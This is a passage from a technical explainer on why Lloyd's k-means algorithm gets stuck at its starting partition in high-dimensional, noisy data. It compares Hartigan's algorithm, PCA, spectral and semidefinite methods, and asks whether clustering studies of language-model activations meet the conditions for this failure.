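which is close to √(d/2c) if the noise dominates. The noise level nearly drops out, and what counts is the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples per cluster. Take the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, where somebody who knew the direction between the means could sort the samples almost without error. With 20 samples per cluster, the gap is 4.9 standard deviations. The chance that even one of the 40 samples moves is below 1 in 10,000.

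With 100 dimensions, the gap is only about 1.5 standard deviations. Each sample has a 6% chance of moving, so two or three of the 40 move in the first step. Those moves change the centroids, so the algorithm can begin to improve the partition, whereas in 1,000 dimensions no sample moves and the algorithm stops at its starting partition.

### From one sample to every partition

To turn a tendency into a theorem, Lederman and colleagues bound the chance that a sample moves although V′ is larger than V. Let Y and Y′ be the squared distances to the current and the rival centroid. For any suitable t > 0,

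P(Y′ < Y) ≤ E[e^(tY) e^(−tY′)] ≤ √( E[e^(2tY)] · E[e^(−2tY′)] ) = [ (1 − 4tV)(1 + 4tV′) ]^(−d/4).

The first step is Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a positive quantity is large by its average. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which separates the two distances without any assumption about how they depend on each other. The last step uses the known averages for sums of squared Gaussian variables. With the best choice of t, the result is

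P(Y′ < Y) ≤ ρ^(d/4), where ρ = 1 − ( (V′ − V)/(V′ + V) )².

Since ρ is below 1, the probability falls exponentially with the dimension, but ρ is usually very close to 1. For the misplaced sample at σ² = 30, ρ is about 0.9996. In 4,096 dimensions, the bound on the chance of a move is then 68%, while the normal approximation gives 0.07%. Most of this gap comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. The two distances share the sample's own noise, so they rise and fall together, and their difference varies much less than the bound allows.

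The bound must then cover all samples and all partitions, so the proof assumes the worst case throughout. It treats every sample as if it were the single intruder, the case in which a move is most likely, and it uses the largest allowed cluster size, because both the noise threshold and ρ rise with cluster size. It therefore has to exclude very unbalanced partitions, and requires each cluster to have more than two samples and a size within q standard deviations of n/2, where one standard deviation is √n/2. For q = 3, at most 2.2% of partitions fall outside these limits.

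The chance that at least one of n samples moves is at most n times the chance for one sample. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to divide n samples between two labelled clusters, so the chance that at least one of the roughly balanced partitions is not a fixed point is at most

2ⁿ · n · ρ^(d/4).

For large n, the noise threshold for all these partitions is about n/2 (with τ² = 1), in line with cτ² for two equal clusters. If the noise variance is b times that threshold, with b above 1, then ρ is roughly 1 − 4(1 − 1/b)²/n². The factor 2ⁿ stops mattering once d exceeds roughly

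n³ ln 2 / (1 − 1/b)².

In its short form, the main result is that if the noise variance exceeds n and the dimension exceeds a constant times n³, then with high probability every partition except the very unbalanced ones is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm. One factor of n comes from the number of partitions, whose logarithm grows with n. The other two come from the distances, because V and V′ differ by a fraction of order 1/n and the bound depends on the square of that fraction. The short form follows from setting b = 2, where the noise variance is about n and ρ is 1 − 1/n².

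The dimension has to be so large because the result holds for every partition. For one partition that the analyst picked before seeing the data, the factor 2ⁿ is unnecessary, and a dimension of order n² log n is enough. But a partition that comes from k-means++, or from K random samples as starting centroids, depends on the data, so the argument for a preselected partition does not apply. The union over all partitions handles this case because, when all of them are fixed points at the same time, the starting partition is a fixed point however it was chosen.

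The theorem is cautious. For n = 40 and a noise variance of 40, its formula requires about 177,000 dimensions to freeze all roughly balanced partitions. The bound for a single partition requires about 53,000 to freeze it with 99% certainty, while the normal approximation suggests that about 500 are enough if the partition is an even random split. Both papers present their bounds as conservative, meant to prove that the failure exists rather than to locate where it begins.

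### What the simulations found

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman tested the argument step by step, mostly on 40 samples from two groups with τ² = 1. They first checked whether a single sample changes cluster in one step of the algorithm, and repeated this 100,000 times for each combination of noise and dimension. In one version, they chose 20 samples at random to form the current cluster. In the other, they built the case most favourable to the algorithm, with groups of 21 and 19 and one member of the larger group moved to the wrong cluster. The theoretical bound held in both versions but was not tight. In a further test, they drew both the true groups and the starting partition by independent coin flips, so cluster sizes varied. In this test, the bound held even at noise slightly below the level the theorem requires.

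They then tested whether a whole partition stays unchanged after one step of Lloyd's algorithm. They drew 20 samples from each group, split all 40 at random into two equal clusters, ran one step and recorded whether any sample changed cluster, again 100,000 times per setting. In high dimensions, almost every partition was a fixed point.

Lederman and colleagues repeated the single-sample test with a less extreme partition, in which the sample's own group made up a quarter of its current cluster and three quarters of the other cluster. Moving the sample to the other cluster would have lowered the k-means objective. In 10,000 trials per setting, Lloyd's algorithm made this move less often as the dimension grew, and rarely in high dimensions. The algorithm can therefore stop when moving one sample would improve the partition, because in high dimensions the nearest-centroid rule usually leaves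 the sample where it is.

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman found the same result when they ran Lloyd's algorithm to convergence. They used 40 samples from two equal groups, with 100 datasets for each combination of noise and dimension, and scored the results by NMI against the true groups. Beyond a certain dimension, the score fell as they added dimensions, even though the added coordinates could only contribute information. Methods that first reduced the dimension made use of that information. The decline was strongest for random starting partitions, but it also appeared when the algorithm started from random samples or k-means++.

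With few samples and much noise, a wrong partition might have a lower objective than the true one, so an algorithm could minimize the objective well and still get a low NMI. Both papers therefore compared the objective of each result with that of the true partition. They scored a run as 1 if its result had the lower objective, −1 if the true partition did, and 0 if the two were practically equal. In high dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm stopped too early, at partitions with a higher objective than the true one.

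Lederman and colleagues extended the runs to 5 and 10 groups, with 20 samples per group, 100 datasets per setting, and a single start per run. For every number of groups, Lloyd's algorithm had low NMI across a large region of high noise and high dimension, even with k-means++. This region extended well into conditions where other methods succeeded.

They also counted iterations, starting at one, so a run that never changes its starting partition counts as one iteration. In high dimensions, the algorithm converged after one iteration on average, as the theory predicts. The effect was even clearer for random partitions.

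In the regime that Lederman and colleagues describe, the algorithm converges quickly because it cannot change its starting partition. Analysts could easily mistake this for a good sign, since speed is one reason for the algorithm's popularity. *How Slow is the k-Means Method?* (Arthur and Vassilvitskii, 2006) constructs datasets on which the number of iterations grows faster than any polynomial in n. It also proves that for normally distributed data in enough dimensions, at least of order n/log n, the algorithm stops after a polynomial number of steps with high probability, but this guarantee covers only speed.

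### Why starting centroids make a difference

K-means++ gave better results than random partitions in these experiments, although the theorem covers both. With a random partition, the centroids used in the first assignment step already include every sample's self-influence. K-means++ starts from K samples as centroids, so the other samples have not yet contributed to any centroid. Their first assignment is therefore free of self-influence and can use the real difference in distance between groups. From the second step on, every sample contributes to its cluster's centroid, and the partition stops changing.

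If σ² = 30, τ² = 1 and d = 4,096, and the two starting samples come from different groups, the formula for noisy neighbours from Vandaele and colleagues gives each remaining sample about an 89% chance of being nearer to the starting sample from its own group. With 40 samples, the first assignment misplaces about four, and most of them stay misplaced because the noise is above the threshold of 18.05. The run ends with an NMI of around 0.5. If both starting samples come from the same group, the first assignment is nearly random and the NMI ends near 0. Lederman and colleagues do not count the first case as a success of Lloyd's algorithm, because the partition comes from the starting centroids and the iterations do not improve it.

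The result then depends on how often the starting samples cover all the groups. With 20 samples per group, two samples picked at random come from different groups 51% of the time. Five samples cover all five groups only 4% of the time, and ten cover all ten groups about once in 2,200 draws. Lederman and colleagues say this is why starting from samples helps less when there are more groups.

K-means++ favours samples far from the centroids already chosen, which is meant to raise the chance of starting with one sample from each group. With strong noise, however, all samples are nearly equally far apart. In the example, the expected squared distance per coordinate is 60 between samples in the same group and 62 between samples in different groups, so k-means++ raises this chance only from 51.3% to about 52.1%. Most of its advantage over a random partition therefore comes from starting with individual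 samples rather than from how it selects them.

If every run starts from a random partition and returns it, keeping the run with the lowest objective only picks the best of a few random partitions. Even thousands of runs would hardly help, because there are about 69 billion ways to split 40 samples into two equal clusters. Repeated runs are more useful when they start with samples as the cluster centers, at least for two groups. About half of these runs begin with one sample from each group, and those runs tend to reach a lower objective. With ten groups, an analyst would need thousands of runs to expect even one that starts with a sample from every group.

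### Limits of the result

The theorem covers two groups. The evidence for more groups is experimental, from runs with 5 and 10. Lederman and colleagues expect the argument for Lloyd's algorithm to extend to more groups with small changes, but they have not published a proof. Their expectation is plausible because self-influence depends on the size of a sample's own cluster, not on the number of other clusters.

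The model assumes equal, independent noise in every coordinate. The threshold compares expected distances, so it depends only on the average noise variance per coordinate. But samples are nearly certain to stay in their starting clusters because the distances sum over many independent coordinates. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, the distances vary more, and some samples may move by chance at a dimension where the model predicts none would. The effective dimension then matters more than the number of coordinates. The model also draws the group means independently at random, spread over all coordinates, so they have no structure that could help or hinder the algorithm.

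The theorem does not establish how often Lloyd's algorithm gets trapped below the threshold or in fewer dimensions. The thresholds for random splits suggest that some partitions can be fixed points while others are not, and the algorithm may make some progress before it stops at a poor result. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman and the later paper both leave this intermediate regime to future work, though it may be more common in practice, since few datasets with n samples have n³ dimensions.

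Expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard way to fit a Gaussian mixture, may have the same problem. EM works much like Lloyd's algorithm but gives each sample a probability of belonging to each cluster instead of a single assignment. Each sample still contributes to the means it is compared with, so self-influence should be present there too. Lederman and colleagues think that EM can also become trapped near its starting point when noise and dimension are high, but they have not analysed it in detail. *Is √d Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) still describes the global behaviour of EM as not fully understood.

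## Can other algorithms find the groups that Lloyd's misses?

Several algorithms can find groups that Lloyd's misses, as long as the groups are far enough apart for the amount of data. Hartigan's algorithm minimizes the same k-means objective but corrects for each point's pull on the mean of its own cluster. For two groups in enough dimensions, it provably ends at the true partition, though the correction hardly matters once clusters contain thousands of samples. Reducing the dimension before clustering often helps too. If the groups are too close together, no algorithm can recover them.

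### Moving one sample at a time

Lloyd's algorithm reassigns all samples at once and then recomputes the centroids. Hartigan's algorithm, which dates from 1975, processes the samples one by one. For each sample, it calculates how the k-means objective would change if the sample moved to each of the other clusters. If any move lowers the objective, it makes the move that lowers it most and immediately updates the two centroids involved. It stops when a full pass moves no sample. A sample that is alone in its cluster stays there, so no cluster becomes empty.

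The change in the objective has an exact formula. Let x belong to a cluster of c samples with centroid m, and let m₋ be the mean of the other c − 1 samples. By the identity used earlier for the averaging step, the summed squared distance of those c − 1 samples to m exceeds their summed squared distance to m₋ by (c − 1)‖m₋ − m‖². Since m₋ − m = (m − x)/(c − 1), this excess equals ‖x − m‖²/(c − 1). Removing x therefore lowers the objective by

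‖x − m‖² + ‖x − m‖²/(c − 1) = c/(c − 1) × ‖x − m‖².

Adding x to a rival cluster of c′ samples with centroid m′ is the reverse of removing it from a cluster of c′ + 1. The centroid of the enlarged cluster is c′/(c′ + 1) times as far from x as m′ is, so the objective rises by

(c′ + 1)/c′ × (c′/(c′ + 1))² × ‖x − m′‖² = c′/(c′ + 1) × ‖x − m′‖².

The algorithm moves x if the rise is smaller than the fall. In effect, it compares squared distances, as Lloyd's does, but first multiplies the one to the sample's own centroid by c/(c − 1) and the one to another cluster's centroid by c′/(c′ + 1).

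On the six points from the first section, Lloyd's algorithm could get stuck at the two rows A C E and B D F, with an objective of 52. Hartigan's algorithm reaches the best partition from there in one sweep.

| Sample | Weighted distance to own centroid | Weighted distance to rival centroid | Result | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.5 | 9.75 | moves | 48.25 |
| B | 7.08 | 16.17 | stays | 48.25 |
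| C | 12.5 | 1.85 | moves | 37.6 |
| D | 0.85 | 14.5 | stays | 37.6 |
| E | alone in its cluster | – | stays | 37.6 |
| F | 29.6 | 2 | moves | 10 |

Hartigan's algorithm gives a sample's distance to its own cluster's center a weight above 1 and its distance to a rival center a weight below 1, so if it leaves a sample where it is, Lloyd's does too. Every fixed point of Hartigan's algorithm is therefore also a fixed point of Lloyd's, as Telgarsky and Vattani pointed out in *Hartigan's Method* (2010). The two rows show that some fixed points of Lloyd's are not fixed points of Hartigan's. An analyst can start Hartigan's algorithm from the result of a Lloyd's run, and the objective will either fall or stay the same.

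### How the weights cancel self-influence

In the two-group mixture, the noise parts of a sample's expected squared distances per coordinate were σ²(1 − 1/c) for its own centroid and σ²(1 + 1/c′) for the rival. Hartigan's weights are exactly the inverses of these two factors, so both noise parts become σ². With r and r′ again standing for the shares of the sample's own group in its current cluster and in the rival, the expected weighted distances per coordinate are

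own centroid: σ² + 2τ² (1 − r)² c/(c − 1)

rival centroid: σ² + 2τ² (1 − r′)² c′/(c′ + 1)

Lederman and colleagues observe that the difference between the two expected distances no longer depends on the noise. If the rival cluster has at least as large a share of the sample's group as the current cluster does, the expected distances favour a move at any noise level. More noise still makes the two distances vary more, so the sample needs a higher dimension to move reliably.

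For the single misplaced sample at σ² = 30, with τ² = 1 and 20 samples per cluster, the unweighted values were 30.31 for the wrong centroid and 31.5 for the right one. Weighting raises the first to 31.9 and lowers the second to 30. The next table uses the same normal approximation as before.

| Dimensions | Chance that Lloyd's algorithm moves the misplaced sample | Chance that Hartigan's algorithm moves it |
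|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 99.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | practically 100% |

Hartigan's algorithm also escapes from an exactly even split, which Lloyd's algorithm almost always leaves unchanged at 1,000 dimensions and σ² = 10. Hartigan's rule removes a sample's influence on its own cluster's center. Of the other 19 samples in its cluster, only 9 share its group, compared with 10 of the 20 in the other cluster. This slight imbalance gives each sample about a 60% chance of moving when the algorithm compares its distances at the start.

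### The guarantee for two groups

Lederman and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no incorrect partition is a fixed point of Hartigan's algorithm if the dimension is high enough. In any incorrect partition, at least one cluster contains both groups. One of those groups makes up no larger a share of that cluster than of the whole dataset, so its share of the other cluster is at least as large. Any of its samples in the mixed cluster is therefore likely to move. If even one sample moves, the partition is not a fixed point, and the proof then adds up the small failure probabilities over all 2ⁿ partitions. Every move lowers the objective, so the algorithm must eventually stop, and if no incorrect partition is a fixed point, it stops at the true partition wherever it starts.

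In its short form, with τ² = 1 and σ² > n, the theorem requires a dimension of order nσ⁴. The detailed version in the same paper is weaker and, as printed, requires order n³σ⁴. For 40 samples and a noise variance of 40, the guarantees begin at about 710,000 and 330 million dimensions, respectively. Both are far above the dimensions where the algorithm worked well in experiments, so the theorem mainly establishes that the correction is sound. It covers only two groups, and Lederman and colleagues expect that extending it to more will take additional care, because a sample could then move to any of several groups.

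Slonim, Aharoni and Crammer had reported part of this contrast in 2013. *Hartigan's K-Means Versus Lloyd's K-Means* describes problems with various noise levels where any random partition is a local minimum for Lloyd's algorithm, but Hartigan's algorithm easily finds the correct solution. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman do not seem to have known this result.

### When clusters are large

For two clusters of equal size c, the ratio of the two weights is (c + 1)/(c − 1). At c = 20, the weights differ by about 10%, so a sample can move to a centroid that is up to 10% farther away in squared distance. The difference falls to 1.6% at c = 125 and 0.05% at c = 4,000. These are the average cluster sizes when four million activations are split into 32,000 and 1,000 clusters, respectively, two of the settings that Shafran and colleagues used. With clusters of several thousand samples, the two algorithms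 apply almost the same rule, so switching from one to the other corrects very little self-influence.

The algorithms can still end at different partitions, because Hartigan's updates the centroids after every move. *An effective variant of the Hartigan k-means algorithm* (Clément and Steinerberger, 2026) compared them on 569 tumours with 30 measurements each. With two clusters, the average objective over 100 random starts was 12.93 × 10⁷ for Lloyd's algorithm and 7.79 × 10⁷ for Hartigan's. Clusters of about 285 samples have weights that differ by only 0.7%, so self-influence is unlikely to explain this gap. With 20 clusters, the averages were 3.46 × 10⁷ for Lloyd's and 0.88 × 10⁷ for Hartigan's. Clément and Steinerberger cite 5–10% as the typical improvement in earlier comparisons, so the gaps on this dataset are far larger than usual.

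Speed is not a strong reason to prefer Lloyd's algorithm. Lederman and colleagues ran Lloyd's and Hartigan's algorithms on a single processor thread and measured similar times, with Hartigan's faster on large datasets because it needed fewer passes over the data. They caution that the comparison could change on graphics processors, which suit Lloyd's simultaneous reassignments. Most analysts probably use whichever algorithm their software provides. The standard k-means function in scikit-learn runs Lloyd's algorithm, while the one in R runs a version of Hartigan's.

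### Reducing the dimension first

Another remedy is to project the data onto their leading principal components and run Lloyd's algorithm there. The means of K groups differ along at most K − 1 directions, however many dimensions the data have, so two means differ along a single line. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, two equal groups produce a variance of 500 along the line between their means, and the noise adds 10 in every direction. Projecting onto that line keeps the whole difference between the groups and discards 99.9% of the noise. The groups are then so far apart relative to the noise that self-influence no longer keeps samples in their current clusters.

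The analyst has to estimate that line from the data, and with few samples the estimate can fail. In 1,000 dimensions, 40 samples of pure noise have a direction in which their variance is about 360 instead of 10, because there are so many directions to choose from. The groups in the example raise the largest variance to about 765, so their direction stands out, but the direction of much weaker groups would not. According to the threshold cited in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model* (Ndaoud, 2018), the leading component carries information about the groups only if Δ² exceeds σ²√(d/n), where Δ is half the distance between the two means. In the example, this holds up to a noise variance of about 100, far above Lloyd's threshold of 18.

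Lederman and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea by splitting the samples according to the sign of their score on the first principal component. They use this procedure to show that a clustering problem can be easy even when Lloyd's algorithm fails. In their main experiments, running Lloyd's algorithm after PCA substantially improved its results at high noise and high dimension. Tang and Monteleoni (2016), in *On Lloyd's Algorithm*, recount a more general guarantee by Kumar and Kannan. Their theorem covers a procedure that projects the data onto K leading directions, finds a good approximate k-means solution and runs Lloyd's algorithm from it. If the data meet a separation condition, this procedure assigns nearly all samples correctly.

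PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of its cause. If the noise in the example had a variance of 1,000 along one unrelated direction, that direction would become the first component, and a split along it would not separate the groups. Keeping more components would recover the group direction, but the unrelated direction would still dominate the distances that k-means uses. Rescaling the components to equal variance fixes this, but it gives weak noise directions as much influence as the group direction.

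PCA can also fail when there are more groups than dimensions. Suppose four equal groups in the plane have their means at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA can't single one out. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, describe the same construction for 2d groups in d dimensions. Analysts who fit 32,000 clusters to activations with a few thousand dimensions are using many more than 2d clusters.

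### Methods that compare all pairs

Spectral clustering computes the similarity between every pair of samples and uses the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as new coordinates. It then clusters the samples in these coordinates rather than the original ones, usually with Lloyd's algorithm. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the k-means objective but represents a partition of n samples as an n × n matrix. The entry for two samples is 1/c if they share a cluster of size c, and 0 otherwise. Searching over matrices of this form is hard, so the method finds the best matrix in a larger, convex set and converts it back into a partition.

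In the synthetic experiments by Lederman and colleagues, Hartigan's algorithm and spectral clustering recovered the groups best overall. Spectral clustering was slightly better at low noise. At the highest noise levels, spectral clustering was better with 2 or 5 groups, and Hartigan's algorithm was better with 10. The semidefinite method did well with two groups but lost accuracy faster at high noise as the number of groups grew.

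Both methods need a lot of memory because the table has n² entries. For the roughly 210,000 activations in the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues, that is 44 billion numbers, and for four million activations it is 16 trillion. Approximate versions of spectral clustering store only each sample's nearest neighbours, but semidefinite relaxations remain hard to scale. Hartigan's algorithm, like Lloyd's, stores only the samples and the centroids.

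### Faces and newsgroup posts

Lederman and colleagues also compared the methods on real data with known labels. The Olivetti dataset contains 400 photographs of 40 people, each with 4,096 pixels. The other three datasets are posts sampled from online newsgroups: 200 posts on 2 topics, 500 on 5 topics and 1,000 on 10 topics. Each post is a vector of 5,000 word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in the post and rare elsewhere. They ran the semidefinite method once because it has no random start. They ran every other method from 500 random starts and kept the result with the lowest k-means objective, or loss. Each cell gives the loss, then the NMI with the true labels.

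| Dataset | Lloyd | Hartigan | Semidefinite | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti, 40 people | 8.53 / 0.74 | 8.11 / 0.77 | 8.85 / 0.72 | 8.95 / 0.83 |
| Newsgroups, 2 topics | 193.72 / 0.27 | 193.46 / 0.54 | 193.54 / 0.48 | 193.48 / 0.52 |
| Newsgroups, 5 topics | 484.04 / 0.24 | 481.72 / 0.44 | 484.29 / 0.34 | 482.89 / 0.37 |
| Newsgroups, 10 topics | 957.43 / 0.23 | 951.96 / 0.31 | 956.88 / 0.27 | 953.67 / 0.27 |

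Hartigan's algorithm had the lowest loss on all four datasets and the highest NMI on the three sets of posts. Its lead over Lloyd's was largest with two topics, where there are the most dimensions per sample. Each set of posts is a single random sample, so a difference like that between 0.52 and 0.54 means little, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.54 is much larger. The Olivetti scores are not comparable with the others because NMI tends to be higher when clusters are small, and the Olivetti clusters average ten photographs.

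On the two-topic posts, Lloyd's loss is only 0.13% higher than Hartigan's, but Lloyd's NMI is half as large. Such a small difference in loss is expected when noise dominates. In the Gaussian mixture, replacing the true partition with an evenly mixed one raises the loss by a fraction of about τ²/(2σ²), because most of the loss is noise that no partition can remove. At σ² = 30 and τ² = 1, the two partitions' losses differ by less than 2%. An analyst who treats runs with losses within a fraction of a percent as equally good may therefore overlook the difference between a good partition and a bad one.

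Keeping the run with the lowest loss is still sensible, but none of the 500 Lloyd's runs on the two-topic posts reached a loss as low as Hartigan's best run. The partition with the lowest loss also isn't always the closest to the labels. On the faces, spectral clustering had the highest loss of the four methods and the highest NMI.

Clément and Steinerberger found further examples when they reran the experiment with a variant of Hartigan's algorithm that moves samples more readily in early sweeps. On the two-topic posts, the variant reached the same loss as Hartigan's (193.46) but a higher NMI (0.62 against 0.54). On the five-topic posts, its loss was slightly higher (481.90 against 481.72), and its NMI was also higher (0.49 against 0.44). Several partitions can thus have practically the same loss but agree with the topics to different degrees, because the loss measures compactness and people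 did not sort the posts by compactness.

### What no algorithm can recover

For two groups, Ndaoud worked out exactly how far apart the means must be for any algorithm to recover every label. As n grows, this is possible if Δ² is above

σ² log n × (1 + √(1 + 2d/(n log n))),

and impossible if Δ² is below it, where Δ is again half the distance between the means. A weaker goal is to recover all but a vanishing share of the labels, which requires Δ² to be much larger than σ²(1 + √(d/n)). Once d is well above n log n, the main difficulty is no longer the overlap of the groups but the lack of data for estimating the direction between them.

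In the Gaussian mixture used here, Δ² is about τ²d/2. The table applies the formulas to 40 samples with τ² = 1. Its figures are rough because the formulas hold for large n.

| Noise variance above which | 1,000 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's algorithm tends to leave a single misplaced sample in the wrong cluster | 18 | 18 |
| no algorithm can reliably recover every label | 28 | 65 |
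| the first principal component carries no information about the groups | 100 | 200 |

As the dimension grows, the threshold for Lloyd's algorithm stays the same while the other two rise. The range of noise levels where the groups are recoverable but Lloyd's algorithm freezes therefore widens.

Ndaoud also found a fast algorithm that reaches the limit, which removes self-influence in a different way. For two groups with means at θ and −θ, a step of Lloyd's algorithm amounts to multiplying the table of inner products between samples by the current labels, coded as +1 and −1, and taking the signs of the results as the new labels. The diagonal of the table holds each sample's inner product with itself, which always adds weight to the sample's current label. With σ² = 10 and 1,000 dimensions, this term is about 10,500, while the other 39 terms add up to an average of 19,500 if all the other labels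 are correct, and less otherwise. A mislabelled sample therefore tends to keep its label until about three quarters of the others are correct. Ndaoud sets the diagonal to zero, starts from the leading eigenvector and repeats the step about 3 log n times. In simulations with 500 samples, random starts appeared to work about as well as the eigenvector.

Correct labels do not guarantee useful centroids. Ndaoud notes that when d is much larger than n log n, it can be possible to label every sample correctly even though any estimate of the direction between the means is almost unrelated to the true direction. A centroid from such a partition would be a poor concept vector.

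With more groups, there can be a gap between what is possible in principle and what a fast algorithm can do. *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016) located this gap for large numbers of groups. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, studied it for data with at least as many dimensions as samples. Let S be the squared distance between the two closest means, divided by 2σ². Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they distinguish three ranges:

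- If S is below √(dK log K / n), no algorithm can recover the groups even partially.
- If S is above √(dK²/n) or above √d, fast algorithms succeed.
- In between, the partition with the lowest possible k-means objective recovers the groups, but no known fast algorithm does.

The objective is therefore a good criterion in this model, but its minimum is hard to find. With two groups, this difficulty disappears.

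Carpentier and Verzelen extended the analysis to more groups than dimensions, with group means drawn at random. For K = 32,000 groups in d = 4,096 dimensions, their formula requires a squared distance between means of roughly √d = 64 times the noise variance, unless the dataset has more than K², or about a billion, samples. Detecting much closer groups would take around 270 trillion samples. These figures omit slowly growing factors and rest on limits for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. These algorithms match the best known fast methods on many problems, and Carpentier and Verzelen regard such limits as strong evidence of difficulty for all fast algorithms, although the standard conjecture behind that inference was recently disproved.

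## Do activation datasets meet the conditions for this failure?

Most large activation datasets probably do not meet the conditions, because their clusters hold hundreds or thousands of samples and much of their noise lies in a small part of the space. Small datasets can meet them, especially if the analyst first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. For datasets between these cases, the answer depends on the number of samples per cluster, the distance between the groups relative to the noise, and the number of directions over which the noise spreads.

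### The conditions in measurable quantities

The theorem about Lloyd's algorithm assumes equally strong noise in every coordinate. The comparison of expected distances behind it works for noise of any shape, as long as the samples are independent. Let Σ be the noise covariance, the matrix that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its trace T is the sum of the variances, which equals the expected squared distance from a sample to its group mean. Let δ² be the squared distance between the means of two groups. For a single misplaced sample, the expected squared distances are then

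own centroid: T(1 − 1/c) + δ²(1 − 1/c)²

rival centroid: T(1 + 1/c′)

If c is not tiny, the factor (1 − 1/c)² is close to 1, and the sample tends to stay in the wrong cluster if

T(1/c + 1/c′) > δ².

For two clusters of equal size, this means c < 2T/δ². With equal noise, T is dσ² and δ² is about 2dτ², so the condition reduces to the earlier noise variance threshold of roughly cτ². The general version is a calculation from means and variances, not a published theorem. It shows which centroid is nearer on average but doesn't give a probability.

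Samples are more likely to stay in their starting clusters when the starting partition is random. In a random split of two equal groups, a group's share of one cluster typically differs from its share of the other by about 1/√(2c). The signal is multiplied by this difference, so a sample in the less suitable cluster tends to stay there if δ² is below about 2.8T/√c. The table gives both limits as a share of √T, the typical distance from a sample to its group mean.

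| Samples per cluster | A single misplaced sample tends to stay if the means are closer than | A sample in a random two-way split tends to stay if they are closer than |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% of √T | 75% |
| 125 | 13% | 50% |
| 500 | 6% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 21% |

An analyst with labelled groups can estimate T and δ² from activations. The observed squared distance between two sample means is too large on average by T(1/c + 1/c′), because each mean still contains some noise. This excess equals the threshold, so a misplaced sample tends to stay when noise makes up more than about half of the observed squared distance. This test fails for clusters found by k-means, because the algorithm pushes centroids apart even in pure noise.

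Treating activations as independent is also a simplification. Tokens from one passage share their context, and a repeated word can produce nearly identical activations. If these near-copies start in the same cluster, they jointly pull its centroid toward themselves, so each is less likely to switch clusters than the formula predicts.

### Effective dimension

Self-influence only freezes a partition if it outweighs the chance variation in distances. Suppose an analyst splits data without any groups at random into two clusters of c samples. On average, the rival centroid is farther from a sample than its own centroid by 2T/c in squared distance. For Gaussian noise, the variance of this difference is 8 tr(Σ²)/c, where tr(Σ²) is the trace of the squared covariance matrix. Measured in standard deviations, the margin that keeps a sample in place is

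(2T/c) / √(8 tr(Σ²)/c) = √(d_eff / 2c), where d_eff = T² / tr(Σ²).

The effective dimension, d_eff, equals d if the noise is equal in all directions and 1 if it all lies along a single line. When d_eff = 2c, the margin is one standard deviation and each sample has a 16% chance of moving, which is enough for the run to start making progress. When d_eff = 18c, the margin is three standard deviations and about one sample in 750 moves.

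A few high-variance directions can make the effective dimension much smaller than the number of coordinates. If m directions hold a share s of the variance, d_eff is at most m/s², so a single direction with a tenth of the variance limits it to 100, however many coordinates there are. In a layer of 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, raising the variance of one coordinate a thousandfold (about 32 times the standard deviation) reduces the effective dimension from 4,096 to 26.

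A low effective dimension prevents freezing but does not make the clusters correct. If one high-variance coordinate is unrelated to the groups, samples move freely between clusters, and the final clusters are slices along that coordinate. These slices don't recover the groups, even though they are no longer an accident of the initialization.

### Many clusters mean many rivals

With K clusters, a sample stays only if its own centroid is nearer than all K − 1 others. Leftover noise brings some rivals closer by chance, and with thousands of rivals the closest of them can beat the advantage from self-influence. In a random partition without groups, a sample has a better than even chance of staying if

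d_eff > c × M²,

where M is the expected maximum of K − 1 standard normal variables. M is 3.2 for 1,000 clusters and 4.1 for 32,000, so the effective dimension has to be above about 10c in the first case and 17c in the second. For two clusters M is 0, and a sample is always more likely to stay than to move.

At a fixed number of samples, though, adding clusters makes each one smaller. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 clusters raises M² by a factor of about 1.6 but divides c by 32, so a finer partition is much easier to freeze.

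### Published set-ups

The next table gives the two-cluster margin for several set-ups, first with equal noise in every direction and then with an effective dimension of 100.

| Data | Dimensions | Samples | Clusters | Samples per cluster | Margin, equal noise | Margin, effective dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Shafran and colleagues | 4,096 | 4 million | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
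| The same | 4,096 | 4 million | 8,000 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| The same | 4,096 | 4 million | 32,000 | 125 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, same study | 2,304 | 4 million | 32,000 | 125 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| BERT, Dalvi and colleagues | 768 | 210,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, smallest run | 2,048 | 10,000 | 400 | 25 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| The same, largest run | 2,048 | 500,000 | 400 | 1,250 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
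| Newsgroup posts, Lederman and colleagues | 5,000 | 200 to 1,000 | 2 to 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Invented example: contrast pairs | 4,096 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The Qwen rows come from a test of how the running time and memory use of three methods, including k-means, grow with the number of tokens. The table includes the posts, which are word counts rather than activations, for comparison because Lloyd's algorithm did badly on them. The last row represents a small study of one property using contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ only in that property, such as a statement and its negation. The analyst hopes that two clusters will separate the two versions.

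The BERT row needs a caveat because Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering, not Lloyd's algorithm. Its early merges depend on distances between single pairs of tokens, so noise can cause errors in a different way, and later steps never undo a merge.

The following table accounts for the number of rival clusters. It gives the share of samples that stay in their cluster in the first assignment step, starting from a random partition of data without groups. The figures use a normal approximation.

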